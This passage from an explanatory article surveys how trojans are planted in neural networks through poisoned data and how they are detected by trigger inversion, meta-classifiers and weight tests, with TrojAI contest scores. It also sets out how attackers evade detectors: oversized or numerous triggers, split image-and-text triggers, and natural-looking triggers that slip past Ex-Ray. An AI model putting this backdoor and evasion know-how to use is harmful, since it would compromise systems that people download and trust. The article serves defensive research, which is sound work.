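# Why trigger inversion and weight-based classifiers beat interpretability tools at detecting trojans

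## What is a trojan, and what counts as detecting one?

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour planted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The network works normally on every other input, so ordinary testing will not expose the trojan. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations on deep networks to 2017. Trojans are a practical concern because many organisations download or buy networks trained by others, never see the training data, and can inspect only the finished weights (the numbers set during training).

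In contests held since 2020, researchers have tried to tell trojaned networks from clean ones. The best scores have come from programs that search for an input that acts like the trigger, and from classifiers trained on many labelled networks. Interpretability tools, which are meant to show a person what a network responds to or computes, have no comparable record in these contests. They have mostly been tested on a different task, in which a person has to name the trigger, so whether they are worse at detecting trojans depends largely on what counts as detection.

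### How poisoned data plants a trojan

Take a network that sorts photographs of traffic signs. In the example from NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology), an attacker slips a few extra pictures into the training data: stop signs with yellow squares on them, each with the label "speed limit sign". Training then runs as usual. It adjusts the weights θ to make the total error small, and that total now has two parts, as Guo and colleagues write it:

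$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x), y) \; + \; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y})$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output for picture $x$, $y$ is the label, $L$ is the penalty for a mismatch, and the tildes mark the attacker's pictures and labels. Training does not distinguish between the two parts. The network can make both small by reading ordinary stop signs correctly and giving the attacker's label when the yellow square is present. The attacker does not need to change the training code. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that worked with only 0.005 per cent of the data poisoned.

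The yellow square is the trigger. The stop sign is the source class, and "speed limit sign" is the target class, the output that the trigger causes. If the square appears on no other signs in the training data, the network may learn the cruder rule that any sign with a yellow square is a speed limit sign, and would then misclassify a yield sign with the square too. A trigger that works on inputs of every class is a universal trigger. When the builders of the contest models wanted a trigger to work on only one source class, they also pasted it onto other signs and left those labels correct.

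A patch is the simplest kind of trigger. Reese and colleagues also describe triggers that tint the whole image like an Instagram filter, patches that work only in one colour or one position, and words or phrases in a text. The target output varies too. In a network that draws boxes around objects, a patch on one zebra can make that zebra's box disappear without affecting the boxes around the rest of the herd.

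The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the network gives the target output. If 95 of 100 stop signs with yellow squares come out as speed limit signs, the rate is 95 per cent. For a universal trigger, Guo and colleagues compute it on triggered pictures from every class except the target, because a real speed limit sign would count as a success whatever the trigger did. The attacker also needs the network's accuracy on clean pictures to stay about where it was. And the trigger has to be rare in normal use, as IARPA's *TrojAI* points out, or it will go off by accident and make users suspicious. (IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, is the US intelligence community's research agency and paid for the largest of the contests.)

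A patch can flip a network's answer even if nobody planted a trojan. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone optimises after training to fool a clean network, behave in much the same way as trojan triggers. So do natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that ordinary training produces, for instance when a network learns to recognise cows partly by the grass they stand on. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout their programme. The contest builders tried to separate planted trojans from these other weaknesses by making the models accurate and fairly robust to adversarial examples, but they only partly succeeded.

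### Five tasks under one name

"Detecting a trojan" can refer to at least five jobs, which leave the user in quite different positions.

| Task | What the user gets | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Label the model clean or trojaned | Grounds to accept or reject the network | Any idea of what sets the trojan off |
| Name the target class | The output to distrust | The input that produces it |
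| Reconstruct the trigger | An input change to test, or to train against | A form that a person can recognise |
| Help a person describe the trigger | Words such as "yellow square", with which to search data or warn operators | Proof, until someone tests the description |
| Flag a triggered input at run time | The chance to refuse that one input | A verdict before deployment |

In model-level detection, the detector has the network but has never seen the trigger. Input-level detection checks the inputs a network receives. One version, from the contractor Peraton, records how a network responds to slightly disturbed clean inputs and rejects any new input whose responses differ too much from those. This protects a system already in use, but it is little help in judging a network before it is deployed.

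Success at one task does not guarantee success at another. A classifier that reads only weights can label a network correctly without giving any hint of the trigger. A reconstructed trigger may work perfectly when pasted onto an image and still look like coloured noise; Reese and colleagues concede that recovered triggers often lack any feature a person could identify. Somebody who recognises a clownfish in a synthesised picture has named a trigger, but may have known from the start that the network had a trojan, as researchers do when they compare interpretability tools on a benchmark of twelve planted trojans. Some contests test these tasks separately. The 2022 competition that *The Trojan Detection Challenge* describes had one track each for labelling, target-class prediction and trigger reconstruction.

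### Two ways to score a detector

A model-level detector usually returns a probability that the network is trojaned. Suppose two detectors look at the same four networks.

| Network | Truth | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | trojaned | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| 2 | clean | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 3 | trojaned | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 4 | clean | 0.20 | 0.001 |

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector ranks a random trojaned model above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Both detectors here have an AUC of 0.75 because they rank three of the four trojaned–clean pairs correctly but put clean network 2 above trojaned network 3.

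Cross-entropy is calculated from the probabilities themselves. It is the average, across networks, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. Detector A scores 0.54. Detector B scores 1.18, almost entirely because it gave network 2 a 99 per cent chance of being trojaned. A detector that always answered 0.5 would score 0.69, so B does worse than that on cross-entropy even though it ranks networks better than chance.

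IARPA's TrojAI programme first judged entries by cross-entropy. To complete the first round, a detector had to score below 0.3465 (TrojAI, 2020), about half the score it would get by always answering 50%. According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors were often right but gave badly calibrated probabilities, and teams spent much of their time on calibration. Teams also learned to keep their answers away from 0 and 1 so that a single mistake couldn't ruin their average. The programme later made AUC its main measure. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) calls cross-entropy strictly more difficult than AUC, and the programme's results support this. In one language-model round, two teams ranked every model correctly, for an AUC of 1.00, but their cross-entropies were 0.32 and 0.28, not far below the first-round threshold.

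AUC is the fairer way to compare methods, but a buyer with a single network has nothing to rank it against. The buyer needs either a trustworthy probability that the network contains a trojan or a threshold that someone has set on similar models.

### Three families of method

Trigger inversion works backwards from a candidate target class to an input change that produces it. The program takes a few clean inputs and adjusts the change until the network assigns them to that class. It makes these adjustments using gradients, which measure how the output would shift if each pixel shifted. A small change that flips many inputs is suspicious. Neural Cleanse, an early and influential version, ran the search once for each class and compared the results. The user gets a candidate trigger as well as a verdict, but the method requires heavy computation, and the basic approach assumes that the trigger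 is small and consistent.

A meta-classifier is a classifier whose inputs are other networks. To build one, a developer trains a set of reference models, some clean and some trojaned, and labels them. Each model is then represented as a row of numbers, such as the mean and spread of its weights or its outputs on a fixed set of inputs, and an ordinary classifier learns to separate the two groups. This classifier can be as simple as the logistic regression on weights used in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. Training the reference models takes most of the time and compute, and classifying a new network afterward takes moments. The result is a probability that the network is trojaned, without a trigger to confirm it.

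Interpretability tools produce output for a person to read, so the result depends on how that person interprets it. Feature attribution marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output. Feature synthesis generates an input that strongly activates a chosen output or part of the network. Other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, break a network's internal activity into many separate features that a person can try to name.

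These categories overlap. Feature synthesis and trigger inversion both optimise an input, but differ mainly in how they use the result. An inversion program measures its size and success rate, while a synthesis tool shows it to a person. Some inversion systems also finish with a meta-classifier. TopoTrigger, from the contractor SRI, reconstructs candidate triggers, then passes their shape, colour and label-flipping power to a classifier trained on labelled networks.

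### How the TrojAI contests worked

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. IARPA hired research teams to build detectors and let outsiders submit their own. NIST did most of the testing. By the final report in January 2026, the evaluators had produced 19,264 networks, about half of them trojaned. The networks ranged from small malware detectors and game-playing agents to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

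For each round, NIST divided the models into training, test and holdout sets. Teams received the training models with their labels, and each model came with a small set of clean inputs, according to *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025). The image round of June 2020 released 1,000 training models and withheld 200. Later rounds released fewer models, partly to force more general methods. The language-model round of April 2024 released twelve and withheld twelve. Every trigger in that round's poisoned models had to have an attack success rate above 95 per cent, so the scores measure detection of trojans that fire reliably.

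Each team uploaded its detector in a software container. NIST ran the container on isolated machines against the hidden test models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could resubmit roughly every twelve hours, which let them tune a detector to the test set by trial and error. The holdout models were there to detect this tuning.

Reese and colleagues explain that the programme also kept the models hidden because it wanted automated tools, and handing the models over would have allowed human problem-solving. That is reasonable for an agency with many models to screen. It also means that a method that produces a picture for an analyst to interpret could not compete unless somebody automated the interpretation.

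Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew. Weight analysis was fast and did best on smaller models with reference sets available, but it degraded on large, complex ones. The scores broadly fit this. On the object-detection round of February 2023, the best inversion method had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.75 for a classifier built on weight statistics. The same weight-based approach reached 0.99 on two malware rounds and one with game-playing agents, and took only about ten minutes to process all the models in the first of these rounds.

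The "arguably" is an important qualification. The research teams wrote the chapters on their own methods. The results table for trigger inversion also includes rounds with game-playing agents, for which the chapter describes a detector that does no explicit inversion and instead trains a classifier on how sensitively an agent's outputs respond to its inputs. NIST warns that a leaderboard score reflects performance on one dataset and does not measure a detector's general quality. The verdict also compares trigger inversion only with weight analysis. An evaluation team tried sparse autoencoders on trojaned models in a study outside the leaderboard.

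## How does trigger inversion find a trojan?

The version of trigger inversion that most later researchers extend or compare against comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). They start from how much of a picture has to change. In a clean network, turning every sign into a "speed limit sign" takes a lot of repainting, because the new pixels have to outweigh everything that makes a stop sign look like a stop sign and a yield sign look like a yield sign. In a network with a yellow-square trojan, the square is enough. The smallest change that sends every picture to the target class therefore cannot be larger than the trigger, and attackers usually keep triggers small so that nobody notices them. For every other class the smallest change should be much larger. If $\delta_t$ is the smallest change that sends all inputs to the target class $t$, and $|T|$ is the size of the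 trigger, then

$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \neq t} \delta_i$$

The left-hand inequality holds whenever the trigger works on all inputs. The right-hand inequality is an assumption about attackers and clean classes, and many of the method's failures occur on networks where it is false.

### Neural Cleanse step by step

The program describes a candidate trigger with two arrays. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the pattern $d$ holds a colour for each pixel. Applying the trigger to a picture $x$ gives $(1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot d$, so the pattern replaces the picture where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. A real sticker has no in-between mask values, but the program allows them because a gradient search needs quantities that can change gradually.

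For a class $t$, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(t,\, f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot d)\big) \;+\; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $X$ is the set of clean pictures, $f$ is the network's prediction and $\ell$ is the penalty for any answer other than $t$. The term $\lVert m \rVert_1$ adds up the values in the mask, so an opaque square of 4 by 4 pixels has size 16. The penalty favors a trigger that works, the size term favors a small one, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. This resembles ordinary training, except that the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the trigger.

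Wang and colleagues' program adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the trigger kept changing the classification of more than 99 per cent of the clean pictures. This makes the mask sizes comparable, because a mask can always be made smaller if it only has to work half the time.

The program repeats the search for every class and ends up with one mask size for each. It then needs a rule for what counts as abnormally small. Suppose a network with ten classes gives these invented results:

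| Class | Mask size | Distance from the median | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 105 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 110 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 102 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 95 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 21 | 80 | 13.5 |
| 7 | 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 108 | 7 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 97 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 103 | 2 | 0.3 |

The median mask size is 101. The median of the distances in the third column, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 4. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 5.93 and puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Each class's index is its distance divided by 5.93. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose index is above 2 and whose mask is smaller than the median, so it reports class 6 as the target of a trojan. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes using the index of the smallest mask as a single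 score for the whole network.

If the score used the mean and standard deviation instead of the median, class 6 would score only 2.9, because its own tiny mask would lower the mean and increase the standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six trojaned networks that read handwritten digits, traffic signs or faces, and on matching clean networks. Every trojaned network had an index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. The method was less accurate at picking out the target class. In a face recogniser that covered 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 wrong ones. Wang and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the extra classes were easier to reach than the others and a user may want to know about them. The test was small, though, and four of the six trojaned networks had the same kind of trigger, a white square in the bottom right corner.

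The search is slow when there are many classes. It took 14.6 seconds for each person in that face recogniser, or 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and Wang and colleagues estimated that more complicated networks could take up to 17 days. They found that the order of the classes by mask size settles after about ten steps, and the remaining steps mostly refine the masks. So the program can stop early for most classes and finish the search only for the 100 most suspicious, plus another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread. This cut the time to 1.3 hours.

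### The recovered trigger may differ from the planted one

Because the search penalises size, it can drop any part of the planted trigger that isn't needed to activate the trojan. The network may also have learned a slightly different shape or colour from the one the attacker used. Wang and colleagues compared the recovered and planted triggers by size and by the neurons they excite. For each trigger, they took the 1 per cent of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most, then divided the number of neurons in both groups by the total number in either group.

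| Network | Planted size | Recovered size | Overlap in neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| Faces (1,283 people) | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| Faces (65 people) | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Faces, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

In the first four networks the trojan came from poisoned data, and the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it. In the last two, the attacker instead picked some internal neurons, designed a trigger that excites them strongly, and retrained part of a finished network. The triggers recovered from these two were about a tenth of the original size or a little more, appeared elsewhere in the picture and looked different. Even so, all six recovered triggers had success rates above 97.5 per cent.

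This matters to anyone who wants to use the recovered trigger for more than detecting a trojan. Wang and colleagues tried to repair the network with the square trigger by switching off the neurons that the recovered trigger activated most. After they removed 30 per cent of the neurons in that layer, the recovered trigger worked only 10.1 per cent of the time, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3 per cent of the time. A defender who tested the repair with only the recovered trigger would have thought the network was nearly safe. Retraining worked better. They pasted the recovered trigger onto clean pictures, kept the correct labels and trained for one more pass through the data, which reduced the original trigger's success rate to below 7 per cent in all six networks.

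### Trojans that defeat the size test

An attacker can evade detection by using a bigger trigger. On the traffic-sign network, detection failed once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the 32 by 32 picture. The limit depends on how much of a picture must change before the network assigns it to a clean class. The limit was 18 per cent of the picture for the ten digits and 39 per cent for the 1,283 faces.

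An attacker can also plant many trojans, so that small masks stop being unusual. If five of the ten classes in the worked example had masks between 21 and 25 and the other five stayed near 100, the median would fall to about 60, the MAD would rise to about 38, and no class would reach an index of 1. Wang and colleagues saw this happen on the traffic signs when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers. The outlier test failed, but the search still recovered a trigger resembling the original for every affected class. They suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the recovered triggers by eye. A person would notice a row of small white squares even if their sizes were statistically normal. Used this way, Neural Cleanse would be close to an interpretability tool.

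Several triggers for one target class cause less trouble. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in nine positions, all leading to the same class. Each run of the search found only one trigger, but one is enough to label the network as trojaned. They had to repeat the cycle of search and retraining three times to disarm all nine.

Triggers that work on only one source class are harder to find. If the yellow square affects only stop signs, a search over all classes must also find a pattern that works on yield signs, which makes the mask larger. The defender can run a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, but 43 classes would require 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues got this pairwise search to work for one planted pair in the digit network and left the larger cases for future work.

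### Starting from a neuron

Gradient search can also fail to find a small, universal trigger, because it can settle in a local minimum, which may not be the lowest. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that a yellow rectangle would make it classify any picture as "airplane". Neural Cleanse had a 60 per cent chance of recovering something close to the rectangle, depending on its random starting point. Otherwise, it settled on a pattern that looked like a wing. A wing is a real feature of airplanes, so the pattern could produce the "airplane" label, but it was about as large as the patterns for other classes, so the size test did not flag it.

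ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) starts by running a clean picture through the network and recording the activation (output value) of every neuron in a layer. It then sets one neuron to a range of values while holding the rest of the layer fixed, and computes how the network's answer changes. In the paper's illustrative example, a neuron has the value 20 on an ordinary picture of an airplane. Raising it to 70 lifts the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2 and changes the answer.

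A trojan should leave a neuron that can push the network toward the attacker's chosen class whatever the picture shows. Liu and colleagues describe an ordinary class as a hill in the space of possible activations, because the network outputs that class only in one region. A trojan adds a ridge that runs across the whole space, since the trigger has to work on any picture. One clean picture per class is therefore enough to find the ridge.

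Some ordinary neurons also have strong effects, so ABS filters them out in two ways. It scores each neuron by the smallest boost it gives a class across all the clean pictures, which removes neurons that matter only for some pictures. It then ranks neurons by the gap between their boost to the class they raise most and their boost to the class they raise second most. In one clean case, a neuron raised two classes by similar amounts, probably because it responded to a feature they shared.

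ABS then searches for a trigger for each of the ten highest-ranked neurons. The trigger, which consists of a mask and a pattern, has to be small and raise that neuron's activation while changing the other neurons in the layer as little as possible. This is usually impossible for an ordinary neuron, because many neurons respond to the same parts of a picture and one can't change without the others. A neuron compromised by a trojan is more independent. ABS builds the trigger on 30 per cent of the clean pictures and measures its success rate on the rest.

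Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks, a far larger trial than the one in *Neural Cleanse*. For nearly all the trojaned networks, the recovered trigger worked on at least 90 per cent of the held-out pictures. The lowest rate was 77 per cent, for a network that locates traffic signs in street scenes. Among twenty clean networks of one type, the highest rate was 80 per cent, reached by two, and most were below 65. The two groups therefore separated well, though the gap was narrow in places.

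On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues also found tighter limits for Neural Cleanse than its designers had reported on other data. It caught every trigger that covered up to 4 per cent of the picture, 40 per cent of those that covered 6 per cent, and none that were larger. It also needed many clean pictures. For 6 per cent triggers, its detection rate was about 67 per cent with all 50,000 training images and 20 per cent with one image per class. Liu and colleagues were testing a rival method, but they ran it five times on each network and averaged the results to reduce the effect of random starting points.

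ABS is limited because it assumes that a single neuron can switch the trojan on and that the trigger works on every class. An attacker can break the first assumption by spreading the behaviour across a group of neurons, and searching over groups instead of single neurons would take far longer.

Trigger inversion methods differ in how much they explain about the network. Neural Cleanse mostly gives a verdict without an explanation, since it treats everything between input and output as a source of gradients. ABS explains somewhat more. It sets a neuron to a chosen value and measures what follows, which is a causal experiment on the network's internals that interpretability researchers also use. If its result is correct, ABS can identify the neuron that carries the trojan and show what the trigger looks like. But it does not describe what the neuron responds to in ordinary use, and it produces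 a score without anyone having to understand the intermediate results.

### Steering the search

Other methods kept searching at the level of pixels but tried to guide the search better. TABOR, also from 2019, adds further penalties to the objective in Neural Cleanse. It penalises masks that scatter across the picture, because a real patch is usually in one piece. It also checks that the picture still gets its correct label when the area under the trigger is cut out, since otherwise the candidate may be working by covering up the object. The trigger should also produce the target class with no picture behind it. These checks draw on research on explaining individual predictions, which also looks for the part of an input that is enough to produce an answer. Researchers later included TABOR in the benchmark of twelve planted trojans, where it was not the best method for helping people name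 the trigger.

TopoTrigger, the SRI system that passes candidate triggers to a classifier, also favours compact shapes, penalising candidates whose masks have too many separate pieces. It runs the search several times and rewards each new trigger for differing in shape and colour from earlier ones, so if one run settles on the wing, the next is less likely to return to it.

Neural Cleanse finishes one class before it starts the next, so it spends most of its time on clean classes. K-Arm, from a team at Purdue University, optimises the mask for one class briefly, then uses the result to choose which class to work on next. It favours classes whose masks are already small or are shrinking quickly, since a planted trigger is usually easier to optimise than a natural pattern. The choice is partly random, so a class that starts slowly can still be picked later. Reese and colleagues show why this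 helps with two of the contest networks. In one, the target class had the smallest mask after a single round. In the other, its mask was still larger than many of the others until round five, so a program that had kept only the smallest masks early on would have missed the trojan.

The Purdue team says in the same report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse and improved accuracy slightly. The time saved is probably more important, because a contest detector has a fixed time for each network and a faster search can make more attempts within it.

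### Triggers without a fixed patch

A photo filter changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the picture, so it has no mask or fixed pattern that a search for a small patch could find. For two Instagram filters, ABS searched instead for a simple transformation that computes each new pixel from the old one and from the highest, lowest and average values around it. The recovered transformations worked on at least 90 per cent of the held-out pictures. Liu and colleagues left more complicated transformations for later work.

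FeatureRE looks for regularity in the network's internal activations instead. According to Reese and colleagues, pictures that carry a trigger may have little in common at the level of pixels, but their activations all lie on a hyperplane (the set of points that satisfy one linear equation) at right angles to the features the network uses for ordinary pictures. FeatureRE searches for a change to the input that produces this arrangement. Its developers tested it on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs), with attacks that included patches and WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image. They report 93 per cent detection accuracy. Using the results to repair networks reduced the trojans' success rate to 0.26 per cent.

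UNICORN also treats the kind of trigger as an unknown. It is based on the idea that every trigger replaces part of the input, if the input is described in the right way. A sticker replaces pixels, while another trigger might replace certain frequencies, which would show up in the pixels as a faint change everywhere. UNICORN searches for the mask, the pattern and the description at the same time, with an added constraint that separates the activations the trojan uses from the rest. In tests with nine network designs and eight attacks, the triggers it recovered worked 95.6 per cent of the time on average.

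That figure shows that UNICORN can find working triggers in trojaned networks. It is a success rate for triggers, so it can't be compared with FeatureRE's detection accuracy, and it doesn't measure how often the same search would find a working trigger in a clean network. Neural Cleanse can only add a patch to the input, and it still finds patterns that change clean networks' predictions. A search that can also choose how to represent the input has more ways to find a working trigger when there is no trojan.

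Some attackers split the trigger in two. In a network that answers questions about pictures, the trojan may fire only if the picture contains a certain patch and the question contains a certain word. Searching for either half alone doesn't find the trojan. TIJO, another SRI method, searches for both at once. It works on the features that the network extracts from each detected object, rather than on raw pixels, because the network combines those features with the text. Reese and colleagues report that this raised AUC from 0.6 to 0.92 on a benchmark of such trojans.

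### Triggers nobody planted

Repeating the search helps with poor starting points but makes false alarms more likely. If a single run misses the yellow rectangle 40 per cent of the time, five independent runs will all miss it about 1 per cent of the time. But on a clean network, five runs also mean five chances of finding a small, effective pattern by accident.

When Liu and colleagues examined clean CIFAR-10 networks with unusually high scores, they found that the recovered "triggers" looked like antlers and made the networks label pictures as deer. Most deer in the dataset have antlers, and the networks relied on them so heavily that a pair of antlers could outweigh everything else in a picture. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a Neural Cleanse trigger for "airplane" that resembled an actual airplane, and triggers with near-perfect success for classes nobody had attacked. It also reports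 that the search could get stuck and miss the simple patches it was built to find.

Ex-Ray, from the Purdue team, tries to determine whether somebody planted a trigger that another program has found. The idea is that a natural trigger should rely on the features that already distinguish the two classes. Reese and colleagues give the example of two people, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. Swapping the noses in their pictures should make the network classify each person as the other. If a trigger makes the network classify Alex as Brian by changing his nose, it is exploiting an ordinary difference between the two.

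Ex-Ray checks whether a trigger depends on the same neurons that separate the source class from the target class. It picks a layer, takes clean pictures from both classes, and looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations it can swap between the two groups so that each group gets the other's label. Requiring the swap to work in both directions narrows the set to neurons that separate the classes. Ex-Ray then repeats the search on the source pictures with and without the trigger to find the neurons the trigger depends on. If the two sets largely overlap, it classifies the trigger as natural. For example, suppose neurons 4, 9, 17 and 30 separate stop signs from speed limit signs. A trigger that acts through 4, 9 and 17 would be classified as natural, and one that acts through 51 and 62 would be classified as planted.

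The Purdue team reports that adding Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41 per cent, of Neural Cleanse by 25 per cent and of an SRI scanner by 2 to 15 per cent. The wide ranges suggest that the benefit depends on how many false alarms there were to remove. Natural triggers were especially common in the second TrojAI round, where the contest builders had not trained the networks to resist adversarial examples. The Purdue dissertation *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks* presents the same feature comparison as a way to detect complex planted triggers. Like ABS, Ex-Ray requires experimenting on the network's internals, and its result comes from comparing mechanisms, which the size test does not do.

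An attacker could exploit the rule by planting a trigger shaped like antlers with "deer" as the target class. The trigger would probably act through the neurons that already detect deer, so Ex-Ray would not flag it as a trojan. Reese and colleagues list triggers that resemble ordinary patterns in the data as an unsolved problem for trigger inversion.

In a contest, flagging a network because of antlers counts as an error, since the network is labelled "clean". But a patch that turns most pictures into deer is a flaw for anyone who relies on the network, whatever caused it, and an attacker who discovers it can use it. Liu and colleagues also ran ABS on 30 networks they had downloaded from the internet and found suspicious behaviour in at least one. With no label to check against, a strong trigger in such a network is evidence of a weakness but not of sabotage.

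### Results in the contests

Most of the figures so far are several years old and come from the developers' own tests. The TrojAI rounds were a stricter test. Reese and colleagues give these AUC scores for trigger inversion on pictures, with cross-entropy in brackets:

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 (0.30) | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.88 (0.47) | 0.71 (6.19) |
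| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.91 (0.37) | 0.65 (1.54) |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.93 (0.34) | 0.61 (1.35) |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 (0.17) | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 (0.48) | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 (0.28) | – | – |

The best score stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 for almost three years, on networks that the teams could not inspect. This is good evidence that trigger inversion works on planted trojans of the kinds the programme used. These scores are well short of the clean separation that *Neural Cleanse* reported on its six networks, but some decline is expected because the contests had many more models and more varied triggers.

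Results also varied widely between teams. In February 2021, methods from the same family scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61 on the same task. Indiana's cross-entropy of 6.19 in August 2020 is about nine times what a detector would get by always answering 50 per cent, so its program must have assigned very high probabilities to the wrong answer for many networks. The results evidently depend on how the program guides the inversion search, how much time it has, and how it turns the recovered triggers into a probability.

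Scanning time became a hard limit when the contests moved to object detectors, where the trigger may affect any of the many boxes in a picture. ABS and Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours on average to scan one such network, but the rules allowed ten minutes, so the Purdue team built a new scanner, ODSCAN, for those rounds.

The last step, turning triggers into a probability, often relies on labelled examples. The accuracy of TopoTrigger's classifier rose by about 10 per cent each time the SRI team trained it on ten times as many networks. Part of its success therefore comes from these training networks, and a defender who has downloaded a single network may have no others like it to train on.

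## How can a classifier recognise a trojan from the weights alone?

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) presents a weight test that needs neither labelled networks nor clean inputs. The test examines only a network's last layer, where the researchers could work out in advance how a trojan should change the weights. Most other weight-based detectors rely on unexplained differences between clean and trojaned networks, so it is hard to know when to trust them.

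### A row of weights that sums too high

The last layer of a typical image classifier turns a list of features into one score per class. Each class has its own row of weights. To get a class's score, the network multiplies each feature by the matching weight and adds up the products. It then picks the class with the highest score. In most common designs the features come from a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so no feature is negative.

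During training, each picture changes the row of class $i$ like this:

$$W_i \leftarrow W_i + \eta\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the picture's features, $y_i$ is 1 if the label is class $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's probability for that class, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The bracket is positive only for the class on the label, so a row grows when the training picture is labelled with that row's class and shrinks when it has any other label.

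Suppose a stop sign with a yellow square has the features (4, 1, 0, 2) and the attacker's label, "speed limit sign". The network gives that label a probability of 0.1 and "stop sign" 0.8. The speed limit row gains 0.9η times the features, so its sum rises by 6.3η, and the sum of the stop sign row falls by 5.6η. Most of these features come from the stop sign, since the square covers only a small part of it. With a universal trigger, the same happens for every other sign. Only the target's row gets positive contributions from pictures of every class, so Fields and colleagues expected its average weight to be too high.

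To decide how high is too high, they used Dixon's Q-test, a method from 1950 for finding a single outlier in a small sample. It divides the gap between the highest value and the next highest by the full range. Take ten invented row sums: 3.1, 2.8, 3.0, 2.9, 3.2, 3.0, 2.7, 3.1, 2.9 and 6.4. Then

$$Q = \frac{6.4 - 3.2}{6.4 - 2.7} = \frac{3.2}{3.7} \approx 0.86$$

The user compares this with a tabled critical value that depends on the number of classes. For eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90 per cent confidence, and the value for ten is slightly lower. This network is therefore suspicious, and the tenth class is the likely target. If the last sum were 3.4, Q would be only 0.29 and the network would pass. (Fields and colleagues used row averages, which give the same Q because the rows are equally long.)

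They tried the test on 174 trojaned and 502 clean networks from the TrojAI data. For triggers that were coloured polygons, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2 per cent of the trojaned networks and falsely flagged 3.8 per cent of the clean ones, but they chose that threshold when they could already see the labels. At thresholds on either side of 0.468, the test missed between 4.5 and 8 per cent and falsely flagged between 1 and 2 per cent. These results are still very good for a calculation that takes almost no time.

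The results for Instagram filters are less clear. According to the paper's text, a threshold of 0.3 missed 2 per cent of these networks with 9 per cent false alarms, but its table lists 16.3 per cent missed at the same false-alarm rate. The table seems more likely to be right, because the paper also reports that more of these networks had low Q values.

A high row sum could come from class size rather than a trojan, because poisoning adds pictures to the target class, and a class with more pictures might get larger weights anyway. Fields and colleagues checked this on traffic-sign networks, where class sizes are very uneven. The target's row stood out whether the class had 210 training pictures or 2,250. Across 40 trojaned and 20 clean traffic-sign networks, the Q values separated the two groups completely.

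The test also worked on both face recognisers whose attacker had retrained a finished network around chosen neurons. For this kind of trojan, Neural Cleanse recovered triggers that looked nothing like the planted ones. In two speech recognisers attacked the same way, the target class's average weight rose while the average for the other classes fell. We would expect this from the update rule, because the brackets for all the classes add up to zero, so whatever one row gains, the others lose.

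But the test missed a trojan in a network that estimates people's ages. The target's average weight had risen there too, but from an unusually low starting point, so it did not stand out from the others. Someone who had the network from before the attack could have seen the change.

### When the row sum stays normal

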